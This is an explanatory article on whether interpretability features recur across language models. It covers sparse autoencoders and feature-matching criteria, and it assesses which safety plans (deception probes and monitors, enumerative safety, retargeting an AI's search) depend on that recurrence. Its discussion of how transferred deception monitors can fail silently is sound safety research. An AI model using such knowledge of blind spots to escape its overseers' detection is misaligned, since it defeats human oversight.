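# Which interpretability and auditing plans depend on strong universality of learned features

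## What it means for a feature to recur across models

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers and connections inside it. *Universality* is the idea that separately trained networks develop similar internal parts. This matters in practice because close study of one model is slow and new models appear quickly. Researchers would like to label the features of one model, or build a deception detector on it, and then reuse the result on a newer or larger model. How well that works depends on how much of what the first model learned also appears in the second.

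### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an *activation*. The length of this list is the layer's width. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studied a small model with a width of 512, while large models have widths in the thousands. An activation of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and one of 512 numbers is a point in a space with 512 axes. A *direction* is an arrow of length 1 in that space.

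A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in the model's activation space. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call this the linear representation hypothesis and note exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models represent in a circle rather than along a single direction.

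A tighter definition is hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked with a popular one, in which a feature is a property to which any sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron (one position in the list of numbers). They conceded that this is slightly circular. It also makes agreement between large networks part of what the word means, so anyone who adopts it assumes some universality before running an experiment.

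Many neurons respond to more than one feature. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and one in Bricken and colleagues' language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues explain such mixtures by *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Overlapping features interfere only when they occur together, and most features are absent from most texts.

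Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance with two numbers. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as vectors arranged in a pentagon.

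The four-feature arrangement is small enough to work through by hand. Give the arrows invented meanings: (1, 0) for Arabic script, (−1, 0) for DNA sequences, (0, 1) for legal prose and (0, −1) for citations. A citation in Arabic might then produce the activation

(3, −2) = 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, −1),

which is three parts Arabic script and two parts citation, with the other two features at zero. Two numbers have served four features. The price shows up on a text that is equally Arabic and DNA: the two arrows cancel, and neither feature leaves a trace.

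### How researchers find the directions

For a real model nobody supplies the list of arrows. The usual way to estimate it is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation *x* as a short sum of directions from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant offset, the *d*'s are directions and the *f*'s are nonnegative amounts. The *encoder* computes the amount for each direction by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. The *decoder* multiplies the amounts by the directions and adds them up. In the example above, an encoder whose weights are the four arrows turns (3, −2) into 3, −3, −2 and 2, then replaces the negatives with zero to get the amounts 3, 0, 0 and 2. The decoder then returns (3, −2).

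SAE training balances two terms. A *reconstruction loss* penalises the squared distance between *x* and its rewritten version, and a *sparsity* penalty, in Bricken and colleagues' design, grows with the sum of the amounts. The sparsity penalty helps select one of the many ways to write an activation. For example, (3, −2) is 3 parts Arabic and 2 parts citation, but it is also 4 parts Arabic, 1 part DNA and 2 parts citation, since the extra Arabic cancels the DNA. The amounts add up to 5 in the first version and 7 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty. To measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, researchers often report *explained variance*, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the reconstruction has an average squared error of 1, explained variance is 0.9.

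The full set of learned directions is a *dictionary*, and each entry, together with the rule for when it fires, is a *latent*. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for the property it may capture. The distinction matters because a list of latents reflects choices about the SAE as well as facts about the model. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same model. The one with 512 latents had a single latent for base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters), and the one with 4,096 had three.

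A latent's *label* is a short description of what makes it fire. People or language models write labels by reading the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, and sometimes by changing the latent and watching the output. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent has a well-supported label, since Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. Labels can also mislead. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026) examined all the latents whose descriptions contained "coffee" and found that only five fired on "macchiato".

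Three other terms build on the idea of a direction. A *circuit* is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that do one job. In InceptionV1, a car detector draws on wheel features at the bottom of its field of view and window features at the top. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads one property from activations. In the two-number example, a probe for Arabic script reads off the first number. A probe's success shows that the activation contains the information, but Bereska and Gavves caution that it does not show that the model uses it. A *steering direction* is a direction that researchers add to an activation, or subtract from it, to change the model's behaviour. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from (3, −2) leaves (0, −2), which represents a citation without Arabic. Bricken and colleagues instead strengthened the Arabic latent. They prompted their model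 with the numbers from 1 to 10, held the latent at its highest observed value and sampled the continuation, to check that the latent's effect on output agreed with its label.

### The universality hypothesis

The modern form of the claim comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers then at OpenAI. It makes three claims about neural networks and labels all of them speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third is that "[a]nalogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

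Olah and colleagues took their evidence for the third claim from image classifiers. Curve detectors are neurons that fire on a curved edge at a particular orientation, and they come in families that cover every orientation. High-low frequency detectors fire where fine detail on one side of a patch meets smooth texture on the other, which often marks the boundary between an object and a blurred background. Olah and colleagues showed both kinds in four networks with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet.

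Olah and colleagues rightly called their evidence that features recur across networks anecdotal. They had tested the curve detectors in InceptionV1 in seven ways, including rebuilding the detector by hand from its weights, but they had not tested the comparison across networks nearly as thoroughly. They said proper evidence would have to show that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and that the same pattern of weights connects them. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, for example, fire on many of the same pictures but are different features. Both features that Olah and colleagues found in several networks also come from the early layers of vision models. It is a much larger step to conclude that a feature as abstract as deception recurs in language models, and they left open whether the low-level cases were the exception or the rule.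 Six years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists universality among the field's core hypotheses.

"Analogous" can be read in many ways. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) narrowed its meaning by splitting the universality hypothesis into two versions.

*Strong universality* is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. If it held for the four-feature example, a second model would also have features for Arabic script, DNA, legal prose and citations, and would connect them to later features in the same way. The raw numbers and the order of the features could still differ, but a complete catalogue of one model's features would also be complete for the other.

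*Weak universality* is the claim that models share underlying principles but implement them with their own, partly arbitrary, features and circuits. Two models might both represent rare properties as overlapping directions, and solve a task by the same general method, while the particular features in one have no counterpart in the other. Studying the first model would then show a researcher what kinds of features to look for in the second, but a catalogue of the first model's features would not carry over. Chughtai and colleagues studied small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, and concluded that the evidence supported weak universality and went against the strong form.

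*Partial universality* is the claim that some features recur across models and others do not. Olah and colleagues had already allowed for "in between worlds" of this kind, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn the rest afresh. For example, a second model might have features for Arabic script and DNA but none for legal prose. Partial universality concerns how many features recur and which ones, so it is not a midpoint between strong and weak universality, which differ in whether models share features or only principles. It is of little use for planning until someone specifies the recurrence rate and lists the features that recur. Even a rate of 80% is little help if the feature a plan was meant to monitor is among the other 20%.

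Even the strong form of universality covers only models with similar training, which Bereska and Gavves specify as similar tasks, data and techniques. A plan that applies results from one model to a successor many times its size, trained on new data with new methods, needs features to recur across a wider range of models than Chughtai and colleagues' definition covers.

### Why "the same feature" needs a criterion

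The first problem with testing any of these claims by comparing two models' activations entry by entry is that the models may have different widths. If one model's activation vector has 512 entries and the other's has 4,096, most entries in the longer vector have no counterpart.

Equal width does little to make two models' activations comparable. A second model could have the same four features as the example, but with every arrow turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Arabic script would then lie along (0, 1) and citations along (1, 0), and the text that gave (3, −2) in the first model would give (2, 3) in the second. Both vectors represent three parts Arabic and two parts citation, yet neither coordinate matches. Worse, the arrow (1, 0) means Arabic in the first model and citation in the second, so a probe moved across unchanged would read the wrong property without any sign of trouble.

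Two models can learn the same features in different directions, because nothing in training rules out a rotation between them. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible transformation to a model's word representations, then undoing it in the next weights, changes the axes but not the outputs. The same is true of the residual stream, the running total that each transformer layer reads and adds to. Other layers do single out individual neurons, but two neurons can still swap places, along with their weights, without changing the output. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports evidence of such a rotation in a two-layer transformer and in Pythia-70m, an open language model. Two training runs that differed only in their random starting point learned feature directions that matched after the right rotation but not before it. Both networks are tiny by current standards.

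So a claim that two models share a feature is incomplete until it names a criterion, and researchers use three.

The first method compares when latents fire. It runs both models on the same texts, records how strongly each latent fires on each token, and computes the correlation between the two records, which is 1 if they rise and fall in step and 0 if they are unrelated. The models' axes and widths don't matter, because the method doesn't compare directions. But the result depends on the choice of texts, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) warns. On a collection of English and Arabic documents, a latent for Arabic script and a latent for any non-Latin script look identical, and the method can distinguish them only if the collection also includes another non-Latin script, such as Korean.

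The *direction* criterion requires a translation between the two models' activation spaces. Researchers run both models on the same texts and estimate a *fitted map*, the linear function *M* that makes *M* times the first model's activation as close as possible to the second model's, usually in squared distance. *M* can be a rectangular table of numbers, so the two models can have different widths. They then apply *M* to a direction from the source model (the one already studied) and measure the angle between the result and the candidate direction in the target model. The standard score is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. In the quarter-turn example, *M* sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the two Arabic directions match perfectly.

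The *effect* criterion compares latents by how they change the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues define a latent's effect as the change in the scores for each possible next token when the latent's contribution is removed from the activation and the rest of the model is run. Two latents are the same in this sense if removing either one changes the output in the same way on the same texts. The comparison requires models that share a token vocabulary, or some way to match one vocabulary to the other.

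The three criteria, direction, firing and effect, can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, and that two latents with orthogonal directions can have perfectly correlated firing, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, if one dictionary has separate latents for Arabic news and Arabic poetry, both along the same Arabic direction, its news latent and a poetry latent in another dictionary could share that direction but never fire together. If legal prose and citations always appeared together and in equal strength, a latent for one would match a latent for the other on firing alone. The proof concerns two dictionaries for a single model, so the disagreement cannot come from a poorly fitted map between models. They also show that when the rest of the model acts linearly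 on the activation, the effect score equals the firing score multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on output, so two latents that seldom fire together cannot score highly on effect.

Geometric and causal measurements also disagree in practice. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audited SAEs against known feature directions, including one SAE that was deliberately degraded. For one of the 22 features checked in the degraded SAE, the closest latent had a cosine of 0.92 to the true direction, above the study's 0.90 bar for success, but it never fired for that feature, and removing it had no effect. Across all the matches, latents closer to the true direction tended to have more specific effects, with a correlation of about 0.66. That is strong enough to be useful for surveying a dictionary but too weak to validate any single latent in it.

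Latents that fire on the same inputs can still differ in their effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models that differed only in random starting point, and found a pair of latents for citations of the journal PLOS One with a firing correlation of 0.98. The latents' weights on the next token, a simple measure of effect, were negatively correlated. Both latents strongly promoted the full stop that comes next in such citations, and the disagreement lay in small weights on tokens that were never likely anyway. When the researchers weighted each latent's firing by its effect on the token that actually came next, firing and effect agreed well. This is reassuring for one-layer models, where a latent's effect on the output is close to linear, but the agreement may not hold in deeper models.

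Circuits are harder to match across models than features, because the connections between features must correspond as well as the features themselves. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) revisits an apparent counterexample to universality, in which small networks seemed to learn unrelated circuits for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). It argues that the networks' internal representations have equivalent geometry and topology. Whether these networks count against universality depends on what kind of similarity universality requires.

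## How to tell how much recurrence a plan needs

Olah and colleagues wrote that a failure of universality "wouldn't be completely fatal" to the study of circuits, but would change which studies are worth doing. If the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared the second case to biology in a world where every species had its own unrelated anatomy, and doubted that anyone there would study more than humans and a couple of domestic animals.

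Chughtai and colleagues similarly argue that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small networks will carry over to the large ones that people use. If it fails, they say, researchers may still learn some general principles from small networks but should shift effort to more automated tools that work directly on the models of interest.

Both conditionals concern the whole research field, and a single plan can need much less recurrence than the field does. For example, Chughtai and colleagues trained a network to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. For any such group of operations, mathematics supplies a finite list of possible circuits, each built on a different way of writing the operations as matrices. This network used two of the six non-trivial circuits on its list. Which circuits a network learned, how many, and in what order all varied with the random starting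 point and the training settings. A researcher who expected one network's circuits to recur in the next would therefore often be wrong, but one who tested every circuit on the full list would find those the new network used. This plan works even though strong universality fails, but few real tasks come with a theory that supplies the list.

### Five questions to ask of a plan

1. What does the plan carry over: a concept, a direction, a whole dictionary, wiring or a threshold?
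2. Between which models does it carry this: to a fine-tune, a larger sibling, another family or the next generation?
3. Does anyone refit anything on the target model, the one that receives the result?
4. If the transfer failed, would anyone notice?
5. What would it cost to rebuild the result on the target from scratch?

Transferring a concept from one model to another requires the least recurrence. "Look for a feature that tracks citations" is useful advice if the target model represents citations anywhere, in any direction. Transferring a direction also requires the target's citation direction to be the same as the source model's, or to be where a fitted map sends it. Transferring a whole dictionary requires this of thousands of features at once. Transferring a circuit also requires the connections between its features to recur in the target.

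A probe's alarm threshold can fail in a second model even when the feature and its direction recur exactly. In the earlier two-number example, a citation in Arabic gave the activation (3, −2), and the citation reading was 2. A probe that raises an alarm when this reading exceeds 1.5 would therefore fire. In a second model with identical directions but activations half as large, the same text gives (1.5, −1). The reading is then 1, so the probe does not fire.

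How much could have changed depends on the choice of models. A fine-tune is the source model after further training, so its axes start out the same and the only question is how far training moved them. A larger sibling, trained on the same data by the same developer, has a different width, so a direction cannot be transferred to it without a fitted map. A model from another family is trained on different data and often has a different token vocabulary. The next generation may differ in all these ways and also have new abilities. A catalogue of the source model's features cannot include a feature that exists only to support an ability the source lacked, however well the other features recur.

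Refitting requires only a linear relation between the two activation spaces, not shared axes. But the fitted map can be wrong about features that are missing from the texts used to fit it. Suppose researchers estimate the map in the quarter-turn example on legal prose and citations alone. Every source activation then lies along the second axis, so the data determine where the map sends (0, 1) but not where it sends (1, 0), the arrow for Arabic script. The map could fit every text in the sample perfectly and still be wrong about Arabic. The same problem arises with rare features in large models. If a feature occurs once in a million tokens, a sample of 100,000 tokens will probably not contain it. The features that matter for safety plans are often rare in ordinary text.

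If researchers add a steering direction to the target and its behaviour does not change, they know at once that something went wrong. But a transferred deception probe that has stopped working gives a low reading, just as a working probe does on an honest model. Average quality scores do little to expose such a loss. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and a reused dictionary misses a feature that fires on one token in 10,000. If missing it adds 10 to the squared error on those tokens, the average error rises by 0.001 and explained variance falls by 0.0001, which is too little to notice. A better check is to train a known flaw into a copy of the target and test whether the transferred tool detects it.

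The more work it takes to rebuild a result on the target model, the more the other answers matter. If a researcher can rebuild a probe on the target in an afternoon, the source model's probe only saves time, and comparing the two is a quick way to test whether the probe transfers. Close study by people can take far longer. Olah and colleagues based their views on thousands of hours with individual neurons, mostly in one image classifier. Automation reduces this work but makes the plan depend on the AI that does it. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term aims, Olah (2023) asked whether people should trust the AI that audits other AIs. He thought many ways around this problem would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

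### Why claims of absence need more

If work on a source model suggests that a target model has a deception feature along a certain direction, a researcher can test this on the target alone. She collects texts on which the target deceives and texts on which it does not, checks that the direction separates them, then removes the direction and watches the target's behaviour. If the suggestion was wrong, she will see the test fail.

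The claim that no deception feature is active in the target is much harder to support. Low readings could mean that the target is not deceiving, that its deception feature lies in a direction the tool does not read, or that it represents deception through a feature the source never had. To rule out the last two explanations, the researcher must either assume a great deal of recurrence or search the target afresh, which she hoped to avoid.

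Suppose a catalogue holds 50 deception-related features from the source, and each recurs in the target with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average, 45 recur. The chance that at least one recurs is 1 − 0.1⁵⁰, which is effectively 1, while the chance that all 50 recur is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. For an even chance that all 50 recur, each feature would have to recur with probability 0.986, and for a 95% chance, 0.999. For a given probability per feature, full recurrence is less likely in longer catalogues. If 500 features each recur with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them recur is less than 1%.

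Assuming independence is convenient but probably wrong, since related features may well disappear together. However the 50 outcomes depend on one another, the chance that all of them recur is at most 0.9, and the chance that at least one recurs is at least 0.9. The two chances are equal only if the features always recur or fail to recur together.

A monitor may not need every feature. Suppose the 50 features cover ten kinds of deception, and each kind activates five features of its own. The monitor misses a kind only if all five fail to recur, which has probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, if failures are independent. The chance that it keeps at least one feature for every kind is then 0.9999. With only one feature per kind, that chance drops to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The recurrence a monitoring plan needs therefore depends on how many separate features respond to each behaviour it has to catch,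 and how likely those features are to fail together. Having many features for each known behaviour won't help detect a kind of deception that appears only in the target.

The same asymmetry applies to warning lights. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* imagines a detector that lights up whenever a model takes on the character of a supervillain. The operator can ignore the light if the user asked for a superhero comic, but discards the text and generates it again if the user asked for help planning a disarmament conference. Such a detector needs excellent recall (it must catch nearly every real case) but can tolerate lower precision (some false alarms). A feature that fails to recur lowers recall, which this design can't tolerate.

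### Enumerative safety: a catalogue of every feature

The most ambitious use of absence claims is *enumerative safety*, which Olah described as aiming to support statements such as "a model will never lie". Such a statement covers the worst case on inputs nobody has tried, whereas machine learning usually measures averages over familiar inputs. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", a way to get at all of a model's behaviour at once, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

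In rough outline, researchers would first solve superposition for a model, so that they can break any activation into its features. They would then go through the list of features and mark those that matter for safety. Anthropic's earlier work on superposition proposed showing that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, rather than that the model has no deception feature at all, because a model that understands the world will have to represent deception, for example to follow a spy novel. The plan therefore depends on a complete account of the relevant circuits as well as a complete list of features.

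If researchers compile a new list of features for each model, enumerative safety needs no recurrence between models, but it does need a complete dictionary of each model, which is hard enough. If they compile the list once and apply it to later models, it needs strong universality in one direction, meaning that the features of the later model (the target) must already be present in the earlier one (the source). The danger is a target feature with no entry in the list, which is the case a growing model is most likely to produce. A source feature that is missing from the target does little harm, since it only leaves an unused entry. The relevant recurrence rate is therefore the share of the target's features that were already in the source, rather than the share of the source's features that turn up in the target.

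A more basic objection applies even within one model. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a plan to enumerate all features and check each for safety assumes a strong version of the feature hypothesis, roughly that a model's activity consists entirely of features that one could list. The essay argues that weaker versions are probably true but the strong one probably is not, and doubts that enumeration is a good strategy without it. If the strong version is false, the safety claim would not cover activity outside the features.

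Olah's note does answer a related worry, that a large model has too many features for anyone to review. Features often come in families that vary along a few parameters, as curve detectors do, and some language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y". For example, a family covering 50 tokens in each of 20 languages would have 1,000 members, but a list of the tokens and a list of the languages would be enough to describe it. Olah compared this to a database, which can have a vast number of entries and still be understandable because it has structure.

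Families could also help with transfer. If a target model has the family's features for 19 of the 20 languages, a researcher would notice the gap and know what to look for, so some failures that would otherwise be silent would become visible. It is unknown whether deception belongs to such a neat family, and Olah's examples were simpler. His claim about recurrence was also weaker than a transferable catalogue would require. He thought it likely that universality would be true "to at least some extent", and that each universal feature would be a stable foothold in future models, meaning that the feature would be present in them.

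### "Retarget the Search" and the natural abstraction hypothesis

The second demanding plan uses interpretability to set an AI's goal. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, argued that if interpretability tools were good enough, people could skip most of the complicated schemes for making AI systems safe. He assumed two things. The AI has an internal concept for a suitable target, such as what the user intends or *corrigibility* (roughly, a disposition to accept correction). And training has given it a general-purpose search process, a part that takes a goal and looks for ways to reach it. The plan then has three steps:

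1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it aims at that concept.

If this succeeded, it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Developers would still need to choose a good target.

The plan requires the AI's concepts to match human ones. It does not require features to recur from one AI model to another, since all three steps take place inside the same AI. Wentworth expects the AI's concepts to match ours because of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which extends universality to brains as well as neural networks. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of his research programme, summarises the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. More specifically, the hypothesis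 is that a short summary captures most of what matters about a physical system from far away, that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same summaries, and that human concepts are among them.

The standard illustration is a gas in a box. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so after a short time nearly all the detail of the starting state is useless for prediction. The energy, volume and number of molecules remain useful. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) stresses that this is a fact about the gas, so it applies equally to human, alien and superintelligent observers. He and his collaborators have generalised this to the claim that information travelling a long way through a system must be approximately conserved and can be read off from many different parts of it.

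The 2025 update also lists what this theory leaves open. The theory constrains which information a mind must keep, but puts much less constraint on how the mind represents it. This makes it less relevant to most transfer plans, because directions, dictionaries and circuits are all representations. Two models might both track the energy of a gas, as the theory predicts, but encode it so differently that no probe transfers between them. In its current form, natural abstraction supports the transfer of concepts. Wentworth describes the study of how networks represent the structure of their environment as wide open.

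How closely must the AI's concept match the human one? Wentworth (2023), in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, answered that an approximate match is enough provided it holds everywhere. Let U measure what people want and V be the stand-in that the AI optimises, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the option that V ranks highest and y is the option that is truly best, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

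The AI's choice is within 2ε of the best one, but this guarantee fails if U and V differ by more than ε in even one region, because the search may go there. Wentworth's example is the Soviet nail factory that planners judged by the number of nails, and that made piles of useless thumbtacks. A good average match between a human concept and a machine one, such as a high correlation on a sample of ordinary texts, therefore gives this plan little support. Wentworth also doubts that neurons, or directions in activation space, are the right units for the comparison, since people picked them for being easy to measure.

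A commenter on the 2025 update accepted that natural abstractions exist but argued that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" depend on the architecture of the human mind. Unlike a gas, a joke may not constrain every observer in the same way. This is a serious objection because the concepts the plan needs are closer to humour than to energy. Wentworth partly allowed for it in his original post, where he guessed that an AI is more likely to have a usable concept of user intention than of human values.

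*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a problem with testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. If two systems have the same goals but one sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, only the first forms a concept of blue. Few people would count this against the hypothesis, since the inputs explain the difference. But if a difference in inputs excuses any mismatch, it becomes hard to name a result that would refute the hypothesis. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay from February 2026, argues that even real convergence would not make alignment easier, because current systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories have filtered it. Such convergence may help a plan that needs human-like concepts, but it offers no assurance once a system works at scales or in fields that human records do not cover.

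Whether models will contain such a search process is also disputed. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter thought that the systems people will care about probably won't. They argued that a model that can run 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it must rely mostly on shortcuts that suggest good plans, and those may suit only the original goal. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a useful guide wherever the exit is. The commenter came to accept the design as plausible but still expected real systems to depend more on the domains they were trained in.

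The same commenter's objection most relevant to partial recurrence is that other proposals for using interpretability lose value gradually as the tools get weaker. If two AIs debate before a human judge and the tools can show only that certain neurons are active, one debater can still point out that its opponent is thinking about pathogens. Retargeting the search gains nothing from tools that weak. Wentworth had already replied in the post to the worry that his assumptions might fail. He wrote that if natural abstraction fails, many of the complicated schemes probably fail too, since its failure could easily make interpretability unworkable altogether. He also wrote that if search of this kind turns out to be necessary for dangerous intelligence, a system without it may not be very dangerous. The first reply is fair against any scheme that needs to read human concepts inside an AI, but it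 doesn't apply to the debate example, where a rough and partial reading still has some value.

### The plans compared

The table applies the questions to these two plans and to the others that later sections examine.

| Plan | What must recur | Does a failure show? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply one model's complete safety catalogue to another | Every safety-relevant feature of the target must already exist in the source, with its wiring | No. An uncatalogued feature gives no reading |
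| Retarget the search | A human concept, inside the AI, that matches wherever the search may go | Not until the AI acts where the two concepts differ |
| Reuse a feature dictionary | Most features, in the same directions or after a fitted map | In part. Reconstruction error shows the overall loss but hides rare features |
| Reuse a circuit finding | The features and the connections between them | Yes, if researchers intervene on the target and check the predicted effect |
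| Reuse a safety probe with its threshold | One property, its direction and the scale of its readings | False alarms show. Missed cases do not |
| Reuse a steering direction | One direction and its effect on behaviour | Yes for the intended effect, less reliably for side effects |
| Compare a new model with a reference panel of studied models | The features that count as normal across the panel | Differences show. A flaw that the whole panel shares does not |
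| Build the tools afresh on each model | Only what the method takes for granted, such as features being directions | Only if researchers test the tools on known cases in that model |

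## Measuring how far features repeat when training is rerun

SAE training starts from random numbers, so two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds can learn different latents. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on each of two models and finds that 60% of the latents in the first dictionary have no counterpart in the second. A second SAE on the first model, with only the seed changed, might also have lacked counterparts for 60% of them. She needs to measure the mismatch between seeds before she can attribute the mismatch to a difference between the models.

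Researchers can retrain either the SAE or the language model it is trained on. If they retrain only the SAE, the model stays fixed, so every difference comes from the SAE. Retraining the language model from a new seed, with the same design and training data, gives two models that differ about as little as separately trained models can. Training an SAE on each model adds differences from the SAEs themselves, so researchers need the SAE-only rerun as a baseline.

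### From two dictionaries to one number

The usual measurement compares decoder directions in four steps:

1. Train two SAEs on the same activations from different seeds. Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so the comparison needs no fitted map.
2. Scale every decoder direction to length 1, and compute the cosine between each direction in the first dictionary and each direction in the second.
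3. Pair up the latents. *One-to-one matching* gives each latent its own partner and makes the total cosine as large as possible, and the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every option. *Nearest-neighbour matching* gives each latent its most similar partner, even if another latent has already taken it.
4. Report the mean cosine of the pairs and the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.

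Here are the cosines for two dictionaries of three latents each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A1 clearly matches B1. Pairing A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 adds 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 to the total, while pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 adds 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05. One-to-one matching therefore picks the second option, although B2 is A2's closest match, and the mean is (0.95 + 0.55 + 0.50)/3 = 0.67. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A2 and A3 with B2, for a mean of (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.68. Under either rule, only A1 passes 0.7, so one latent in three has recurred, even though the mean makes the dictionaries look fairly similar.

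One-to-one matching also miscounts latents that split. Suppose A1 fires on all base64 text, and the second dictionary has two latents along A1's direction that divide this text between them. One-to-one matching can pair A1 with at most one of them, so the other is left without its true partner even though no feature is missing. Suvorikova and colleagues handle this case with *optimal transport*. They give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, then spread that weight over the other dictionary's latents at the lowest total cost. If the two latents carry 80% and 20% of A1's weight, transport assigns them those shares. Their firing similarities to A1 are √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45, so only the larger one would pass a 0.7 threshold on firing similarity.

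### Retraining only the dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025) made seed dependence a central worry with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. They then matched the two sets of latents one-to-one, first by decoder directions and again by encoder weights. They called a latent *shared* if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called the others *orphans*. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested.

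Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs in all on the Pythia layer, and the share of latents with no counterpart in another run fell slowly as they added runs. With all nine, about 35% of the latents in each SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That is roughly 11,500 latents per SAE, or over 100,000 in total. The best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero, which suggests that further runs would keep turning up new latents. This is a problem for enumerative safety, which needs a complete catalogue, because the list is already incomplete for one layer of one small model.

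Some orphans are interpretable. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the latent fired. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better labels on average, but anyone who trained only the second SAE would have had no latent for those citations.

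*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measures recurrence for each latent separately. The researchers trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 75%. Comparing only two runs would have shown this average, but not whether every latent had a 75% chance of recurring or three-quarters always recurred and the rest never did. Across all the runs, about 52% of latents were *stable*, recurring in at least 91 of the other 95, and about 10% were *unstable*, recurring in at most four.

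The matching rule does not explain why 75% is so far above Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest neighbours, but one-to-one matching gave them almost the same set of matched latents. They did compare decoder directions only, and they used a different model and a dictionary half the size. The design of the SAE matters too:

| SAE design | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
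|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of the amounts | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK: keep only the 64 largest amounts per token | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK: one dictionary trained for several limits at once | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU: a learned firing threshold for each latent | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

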